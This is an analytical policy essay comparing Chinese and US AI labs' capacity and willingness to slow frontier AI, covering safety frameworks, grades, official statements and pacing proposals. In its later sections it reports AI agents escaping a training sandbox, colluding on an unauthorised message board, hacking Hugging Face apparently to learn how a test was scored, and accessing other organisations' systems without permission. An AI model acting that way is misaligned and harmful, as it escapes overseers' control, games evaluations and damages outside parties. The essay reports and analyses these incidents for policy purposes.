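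ChinaTalk reached its verdict in early 2025, and the companies have grown since. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Z.ai planned to spend the proceeds of a Chinese stock market listing on its own AGI work. ChinaTalk said its view would change if the government or major investors began to concentrate resources radically and also changed their tone. The companies' expansion partly meets that condition, but there is still no public sign of a state project to pool the country's chips for AGI.

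Hiring costs money, so the expansion is stronger evidence of the founders' seriousness than their statements are, but it doesn't show what they would do during an American pause. DeepSeek would also need more staff if it only wanted to keep up with Alibaba and serve more customers.

Government favour towards a company is also hard to interpret. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Believer took these meetings as a sign of state support for DeepSeek's ambitions, while the Skeptic noted that the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and the carmaker BYD. Premier Li Keqiang had praised Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, years before regulators cracked down on the company.

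China may be giving models away as part of a state strategy that has little to do with AGI. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that China deliberately distributes open-weight models, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The Republican chairmen who led the inquiry compare this with the spread of cheap Huawei telephone equipment. If they are right, Beijing wants market share and influence, which fits the reading that Chinese policy emphasises using AI. The charge is worrying for other reasons, but it is not evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence.

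### The security ministry and the military

Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article on the dangers of AI on 13 September 2026. He told readers to "seize the initiative", almost Xi's words, and also to recognise the risks and "hold the bottom line". The article lists risks in six areas: political security, cybersecurity, state secrets, the balance of technological development, social governance and the nature of war. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

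The list reflects a security official's worries. Political rumours and hostile propaganda come first, and none of the six headings is about people losing control of AI. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who calls for AI 安全 may be thinking of censorship or foreign hackers rather than loss of control. An American who reads "AI safety" in a translation could easily overestimate how much the two governments agree.

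Chen's article also gives some support to the "in response" reading of the China claim. An intelligence chief who thinks American models can find weaknesses in China's power grid and banks has a reason to want equally good Chinese models, at least for defence. That reason would be weaker if the United States had no such models, but Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber already exist, and stopping work on their successors would not remove them.

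The armed forces are harder to judge. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Chen writes that whoever can use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in battle. Both statements concern faster targeting and better analysis, which do not require AGI. The House report has an annex on Z.ai and the People's Liberation Army's cyber force. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny American allegations of military ties.

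Such ties would not distinguish Chinese labs from American ones. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. American companies do this openly, under contracts that journalists and Congress can ask about. The Chinese military's purchases are harder to follow, so outsiders would be less likely to notice if it ordered a dangerous model that no company would sell to the public.

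### Rules that bind the labs

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion, it must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules require content to reflect "core socialist values", and the authorities test whether a chatbot refuses to answer forbidden questions.

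These rules slow companies down. ChinaTalk's Skeptic describes China as "speed-walking with a leash". Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for final regulations and approval before releasing it to everyone. A government that put winning a race above everything else would probably not have held back its leading chatbot while ChatGPT was spreading around the world.

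But the rules mainly concern what a product tells the Chinese public. They don't apply to a model that a lab only develops or uses internally, which is where a dangerous capability would first appear. They also didn't stop Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which can turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. China's delays therefore show that the government will put political control ahead of speed, but they are weaker evidence that it would do the same for biosecurity.

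Officials have started to address the wider risks. In 2024 Chinese authorities issued a governance framework, revised in September 2025, that warns about loss of control and about AI that spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to improve its monitoring of AI risks but sets no limits on model capabilities. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026) reports that Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. By December it had not passed one. Chen complains in his article that existing law keeps falling behind the technology, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presents his call for a comprehensive system of risk control as urgent.

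### What the labs promised and what they delivered

Chinese labs have also made voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined American and European companies in promising to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, a plan for handling severe risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the AI Safety Commitments, drafted by an industry alliance close to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices and support research on the risks of advanced AI. The document sets no penalties for companies that break these promises.

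In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers. It defines a "yellow line" as an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a "red line" as a level of danger at which developers should stop deployment or development until they have reduced the risk. The laboratory then tested Chinese and Western models for skills such as hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It reported that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line.

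| Promise or rule | What it called for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Assessment and registration before a public launch | Companies waited for approval |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A published plan for severe risks by February 2025 | Zhipu was still developing an existential-risk plan in December 2025 |
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Testing, safety teams and openness | Few published results |
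| Shanghai and Concordia framework, 2025 | Thresholds for stopping | Published tests by the laboratory, but no duty on companies |
| Comprehensive AI law | Not yet settled | Still in preparation in December 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) is the source for Zhipu's plan. It listed the plan and Meta's new safety framework among the steps forward by companies ranked below the top three.

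The promise to publish safety tests is the easiest to check. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one at or before launch. Another 813 had no safety disclosure, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no matching result.

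This is a poor record, although the percentage makes it look worse than it is. The count includes models released before the companies had promised anything, and a large company may release dozens of small variants that pose no serious danger. A more useful figure would cover only each company's strongest models since the start of 2025, with the same count for American labs. The companies may also have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek published a safety report on its reasoning model R1 in a *Nature* article in September 2025, eight months after making the model available for anyone to download. That was too late to inform the decision to release it, though the report can still help other researchers.

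Private testing would matter for the claim that Chinese labs will build dangerous AI, because a lab that looks for dangerous skills can at least hold something back. There are few public signs that Chinese labs have held anything back. One is Z.ai's two-week delay before it published the weights of GLM-5.3, and the company gave up very little by waiting.

### How outsiders grade the labs

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development and organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Its panel of experts grades companies in the United States, China and Europe on the same scale. In July 2026, the institute covered nine companies and six areas of safety practice. In the table, the top three grades come from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the scores, out of 4, come from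 eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Home | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 1 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | US | 2 | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 3 | C (2.01) |
| Meta | US | 4 | Pass |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | China | 5 and 6 | Pass |
| xAI | US | 7 | F |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | China, France | 8 and 9 | F |

The best American labs are clearly ahead, but two Chinese companies ranked above Elon Musk's xAI, which had been fourth in the previous edition. Alibaba Cloud rose several places from last, while DeepSeek fell to a failing grade. Labs within each country differ enough that "Chinese labs" and "US labs" are rather crude categories for judging safety.

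The grades combine risk assessment with governance and transparency, so a secretive company with careful engineers could score lower than an open one with careless engineers. As eWeek points out, they do not certify how safely a particular model behaves. American companies also have more practice at writing documents that American reviewers will recognise. Grades for present policies are also weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure. According to Axios, the reviewers found that four American labs, including the top three, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

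The poor grades make it more believable that a Chinese lab would release something dangerous through carelessness. They are weaker evidence that it would keep building after US labs stopped. Mistral also failed, and few people take that as evidence that France is determined to build dangerous AI regardless.

### Chinese replies to the calls for a slowdown

People who hold the China claim often cite Beijing's reaction to Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development. The best-known phrase in that reaction, "Cold War playbook", came from an editorial in the Global Times, a Party-controlled newspaper. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, presents China's commerce ministry as replying to the essay and calling it further proof of American "technological hegemony". But Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s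 call to curb China's AI development*, explain that the ministry was rejecting American accusations of distillation. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) also connects the ministry's remarks with distillation.

The foreign ministry gave a milder reply when asked about Amodei's essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI and that all parties should work together. He did not say whether China would agree to slow down.

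The replies were to an essay in which Amodei said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. He asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as hoping that such measures would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China.

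Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst, told the newspaper that these two aims contradicted each other. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. The criticism about contradictory aims is more than propaganda. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. Amodei could answer that a US lead would give China a reason to bargain, which is a coherent strategy. But no government would welcome a plan from someone who openly hopes its country will fall further behind.

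Chinese rejection of this package therefore does almost nothing to distinguish the "regardless" reading from the "in response" reading, because a government determined to race would reject it and so would one willing to accept equal limits. The comparison below uses invented figures and starts from a 50 per cent chance that Chinese labs would keep building while US labs held back.

| Chinese reaction | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Estimate afterwards |
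|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls | 97% | 93% | 51% |
| Senior adviser rejects slower development in general | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| Rejects equal, checkable limits with no new chip controls | 80% | 40% | 67% |

Gao Wen directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. On 2 December he told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", the South China Morning Post reported the next day. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him opposing, in the same speech, restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao had earlier written in the People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers.

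Gao's remark is better evidence than the September editorial because he objected to slower development itself, not only to American chip controls. But Kanchwala reports that Gao also wants restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Headlines about a Chinese refusal tended to leave this out. Amodei's proposed limit on AI that improves itself might cover some of the same systems.

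The other speakers in Hong Kong held different views. Xue Lan, who heads an institute on AI governance at Tsinghua University, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. He also said that evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. That is close to Mike Johnson's position that companies should slow down if they want to.

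Gao, Xue and Gong advise the government but do not decide for it, and none of them runs one of the companies that make China's leading commercial models. Donald Trump also rejected the slowdown, and Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy". If rejecting Amodei's proposal proves that a country will race whatever its rival does, it proves this about the United States too.

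Chinese commentators make the corresponding argument about US labs. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) says that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief, and it points to Anthropic's huge purchases of computing power and its plans to sell shares. This is a fair test of sincerity, and it applies equally to DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose expansion would fit poorly with any future Chinese promise to hold back.

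### The five questions for Chinese labs

The answers below use the likelihood terms of the US intelligence directive, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. The confidence column shows the quality of the evidence.

| Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can they? | Chinese labs have already built models with advanced hacking skills. They will likely match most new US capabilities within a year while US labs keep advancing. | High on hacking, moderate on the rest |
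| Do they mean to? | Several founders very likely intend to build AGI. A national crash programme for AGI is unlikely to exist. | Moderate on founders, low on the government |
| Would they do so whatever the other side does? | They would likely keep improving general models through a one-year pause by US labs alone. | Low |
| What would hold them to it? | Competition at home would likely keep them building. They would very likely stop, at least in public, if Beijing ordered it. | Moderate |
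| Can an outsider check? | Outsiders can very likely measure an open model's skills within weeks of release. They are unlikely to see a secret military model in time. | High on open models, low on secret ones |

Confidence is lowest on the third question because US labs have never stopped long enough for anyone to see how Chinese labs respond. The estimate is based mainly on commercial motives. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete with one another as well as with OpenAI, and none of them would want to stop improving its models while the others continued. Their progress would probably slow without American models to learn from, so they could keep improving and still reach some dangerous capabilities later than they otherwise would, or not at all.

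If Washington proposed a joint pause with equal limits that both sides could check, and no longer tied those limits to chip controls, the chance that Chinese labs would carry on regardless should be lower, perhaps roughly even. Chinese officials have said they want cooperation, but saying so doesn't commit them to anything, and nobody has publicly offered them terms that would test whether they mean it.

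Under the fourth answer, the claim about China depends heavily on a few people. Beijing made Baidu wait for permission to release a chatbot, and in 2020 it halted the stock market listing of Jack Ma's finance company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Leaders with that much power over companies could stop a dangerous project faster than Congress could, but they could also order one and keep it secret.

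If the Chinese government began moving chips from many companies into one large AGI project, as ChinaTalk suggested watching for, the estimated chance of a national race should rise sharply. The "regardless" reading would be stronger if China refused equal limits that came without chip controls. If a leading Chinese lab withheld a model's weights because its own tests had found a serious danger, and lost customers to a rival as a result, that would be good evidence that some Chinese labs can hold back too.

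## What US labs have promised and done

Mike Johnson's claim that AI companies "can self-regulate" goes further than the companies' own promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed safety policies, but both make some of their restraint conditional on what rivals do. Those rivals include Chinese labs, so the belief that Chinese labs will be reckless can weaken US labs' promises to be careful.

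### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen that could kill millions. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

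A halt in development would be restraint that puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, because rivals could overtake it in the meantime. But OpenAI decides when a halt begins and ends. A group of its senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

In the post announcing the framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would do so only if it confirmed that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day.

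The third condition is easier to meet than it looks, because once anyone can download a dangerous model, releasing a second one adds less risk. One careless release therefore makes the next easier to justify. The weapons scientist in Jonathan Glover's example reasoned similarly.

The clause covers developers in any country, and a Chinese lab may already have come close to triggering it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks and has safeguards that often fail. One way to reach OpenAI's High threshold for hacking is to automate both finding and exploiting important software flaws, and the Firefox test showed only that the model can exploit them. Still, a company that wanted to use the clause could plausibly argue that GLM-5.3 triggers it.

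### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, made a much narrower exception. The company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. It also promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February and dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, a view Johnson contradicted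 in September.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives the company's reasons for withdrawing the promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means the company withdrew the promise before the promise had been tested.

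The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish risk reports with outside review. It recommends that every developer meet a much harder standard, by making a strong argument that even hackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves have no dangerous goals. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", but it has separately committed to stay in line with them when it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

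*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The company also promised to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost, so a clause about rivals can raise standards as well as lower them. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that many now expected safety efforts that would not interfere much with its business plans.

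It was more honest for Anthropic to withdraw its 2023 promise openly than to leave it in place and ignore it later. But for two and a half years the promise had looked like evidence that the company would accept a pause even if it put it at a competitive disadvantage, and the company gave the promise up when competition made that disadvantage seem real. Other unilateral promises deserve less trust as a result, including any that Chinese labs might make.

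### How the China claim enters the promise

If nobody can tell what a secretive Chinese lab is doing, OpenAI's requirements still apply, because its clause keeps them in place unless the company confirms that a rival has been careless. Anthropic's strictest commitments may not apply, because the company takes them on only if it is confident that rivals are being careful.

A simple calculation shows how much such clauses matter. Let c be the chance that some rival releases a dangerous model without good safeguards. Suppose a US lab would keep a costly safeguard 90 per cent of the time if no rival did that, and 30 per cent of the time if one did. Its overall chance of keeping the safeguard is

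0.9 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × c.

Raising c from 20 to 90 per cent lowers the result from 78 to 36 per cent. The figures are invented, but anyone who is sure Chinese labs will be reckless should expect less restraint from a US lab with a clause like this.

OpenAI's clause also requires much less than the "regardless" reading of the China claim does. A single careless release would meet that requirement, even if Chinese labs would have stopped had US labs stopped first.

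### The labs ask for a slower pace

In the second half of 2026, many people at the leading labs said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They also say that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

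If the signatories are right, US labs will not accept costly restraint on their own. Their view deserves weight because they know their employers better than outsiders do. Some of them also run the companies. They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. But the belief that no lab can stop alone is also convenient for anyone who wants to continue.

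By early September OpenAI was making a similar appeal, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported for Axios in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 21 September the company asked for shared international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The same post listed building an automated AI researcher as part of the first of OpenAI's three main goals. Under OpenAI's own framework, a "superhuman research-scientist agent" would count as a Critical capability and require a halt until the company had specified suitable safeguards. An automated researcher could fall short of superhuman, but OpenAI is deliberately working towards the kind of ability that its policy treats as most dangerous.

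Amodei's proposal was more detailed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

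1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which makes a company easier to check but does not slow it down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also means that Anthropic's support is little evidence of what it would do if its rivals refused. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also suggests that the company was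 still waiting for its rivals. It gives figures for how much research AI does at the company, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power, and the company expects those figures to shift "if there were coordination on pacing".

By November Amodei had gone further, setting out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic had also written in its paper on 2028 that democracies must lead in AI.

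Amodei therefore uses the China claim to argue against stopping, but not against slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's reply to people who cite China against any safety measure, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to allow reasonable precautions. This position is more moderate than Johnson's, but it still relies on a forecast about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei does not fully support his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead, because he does not establish which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much or for how long.

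### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control:

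- internal controls on a model's abilities and behaviour, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it leaves open writing the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

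The four layers could help a lab notice a dangerous ability, and a board committee might act on a warning that executives would prefer to ignore. But they never require a company to stop or slow down. The accord is similar in form to the AI Safety Commitments that Chinese companies signed in 2024, which also set no penalties. An American who thinks the Chinese document is worthless therefore needs a reason to trust the American one. Possible reasons include American institutions such as a freer press and courts that hear lawsuits against AI companies, but these exist independently of the accord.

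### Limits on ability and limits on speed

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made OpenAI's own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the plan has two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab should pass each one only after showing that it has enough safeguards. OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

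OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure. It shows how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

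OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record on this measure in November. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its own curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he doubts that loss is a good basis for a limit, because labs measure it after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay at the limit and still make its model more capable with more reinforcement learning.

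The two companies' proposals would have different effects on a lead, because a limit on ability tends to shrink it while a limit on speed protects it. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and a limit on ability holds it back for four months while it works on safeguards. If the follower has its own safeguards ready when it reaches the limit, the lead shrinks to two months. If everyone must instead advance at half speed, the follower still has six months of normal progress to make up, which takes it twelve months.

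*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race. Amodei emphasises limits on the rate of progress, while OpenAI proposes limits on ability, so each company favours the approach that would suit its position. That could be a coincidence, and there are arguments for both approaches. But the companies may find it harder to agree on a particular limit than on the need for one.

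### What the labs held back

Anthropic's clearest act of restraint came in April 2026, months before the essays, when it gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It had judged that the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in the ability to find them.

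On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By waiting, it had given up about two months of general sales, a real sacrifice because another American model had made a similar jump in April and Anthropic could not count on a long lead. But Anthropic could still use its own model, and it gained publicity and grateful partners. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will postpone a release to give defenders time, and weaker evidence that it would let a rival overtake it.

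A second case became public on 5 December. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had each separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. This is much like the confidential channel in Ding's model of safety warnings, although rivals can still learn from the public statement that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them.

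The two companies gave up some scientific credit by keeping the methods secret. But almost any company would have done the same, because publishing an attack on widely used cryptography would endanger its own systems and customers and invite lawsuits. The decision was responsible, but it is weak evidence of how either company would behave if restraint required a greater sacrifice.

Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says it did this "at a real competitive cost". If so, a US lab slowed its own progress while its rivals carried on, which is what the restraint claim predicts.

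OpenAI may instead have paused to protect itself, since a company whose agents can escape has to repair the sandbox, just as an airline grounds planes with a suspected fault. Suppose a lab willing to accept costly restraint would pause after such an escape 80 per cent of the time, and an unwilling lab 40 per cent of the time. If the initial probability that OpenAI is the first kind of lab is 50 per cent, the pause raises it to 67 per cent. A pause of several months would raise it further, because a company that only wanted to fix the sandbox would have less reason to wait so long. By November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market.

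### What they did not prevent

The break-in that alarmed Amodei happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, the evaluation group, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

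The break-in raises the basic question of whether a lab that wants to hold a capability back can do so. OpenAI did not choose to attack anyone, so the incident doesn't show a company deciding to race. But a promise to withhold a dangerous model protects outsiders only if the model stays within the lab's systems. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its own models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

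Basu cites a New York Times report that is more damaging to the claim that labs intend to be careful. According to the report, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state's claims are only allegations, but if the case goes ahead, the court may require OpenAI to produce internal messages, which would reveal more about its intentions than a published policy does.

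The companies have also kept releasing products and raising money. On the day Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI introduced tools meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Reuters had just described Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing. In it, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In November, two months after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

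None of this strictly contradicts the essays. Amodei had said pacing did not mean halting training, and a company that expects to slow down together with its rivals has no reason to slow down first. But we would expect labs that hold back only when everyone else does to act this way.

### Which acts were costly signals

An act supports the restraint claim in its costly form only if a lab that cared mainly about winning would probably have acted differently.

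| Act | What the lab gave up | Why a lab set on winning might do it too | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, September | Training time on its best models | It had to repair the sandbox | Moderate |
| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, April | About two months of general sales | Publicity, partners, fear of blame | Moderate |
| OpenAI's delay of its stock market listing | Easier access to money | Private investors were still offering billions | Low to moderate |
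| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | Customers and regulators may reward it | Low to moderate |
| Both companies' published loss curves | A little information | Rivals learn how far ahead they are, but not how to catch up | Low |
| Both companies' withheld cryptography | Scientific credit | Publishing would have been reckless and bad for business | Low |
| Signing the accord | Almost nothing | It cost almost nothing | Very low |

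Altman said OpenAI would delay the listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could make later restraint easier, because a private company does not have to answer to public shareholders every quarter. A company facing lawsuits and a falling market for AI shares would also have reasons other than safety to wait.

Several of these acts are better evidence of the labs' intentions than any statement the labs have published. But in each case the lab gave up only weeks or months, some information, or some money. No American lab has publicly shelved a finished model that would have put it ahead of its competitors.

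### The critics and the labs' replies

Karpf's main objection is to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is leading that race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market worth $30 trillion. No evidence about Amodei's character would answer this objection, because it concerns the incentives of whoever runs the company next.

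Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. A leading company might welcome safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or a limit on the pace of development that protects its lead. Some also see the warnings as marketing, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Global Times and several Chinese commentators made versions of both charges in September.

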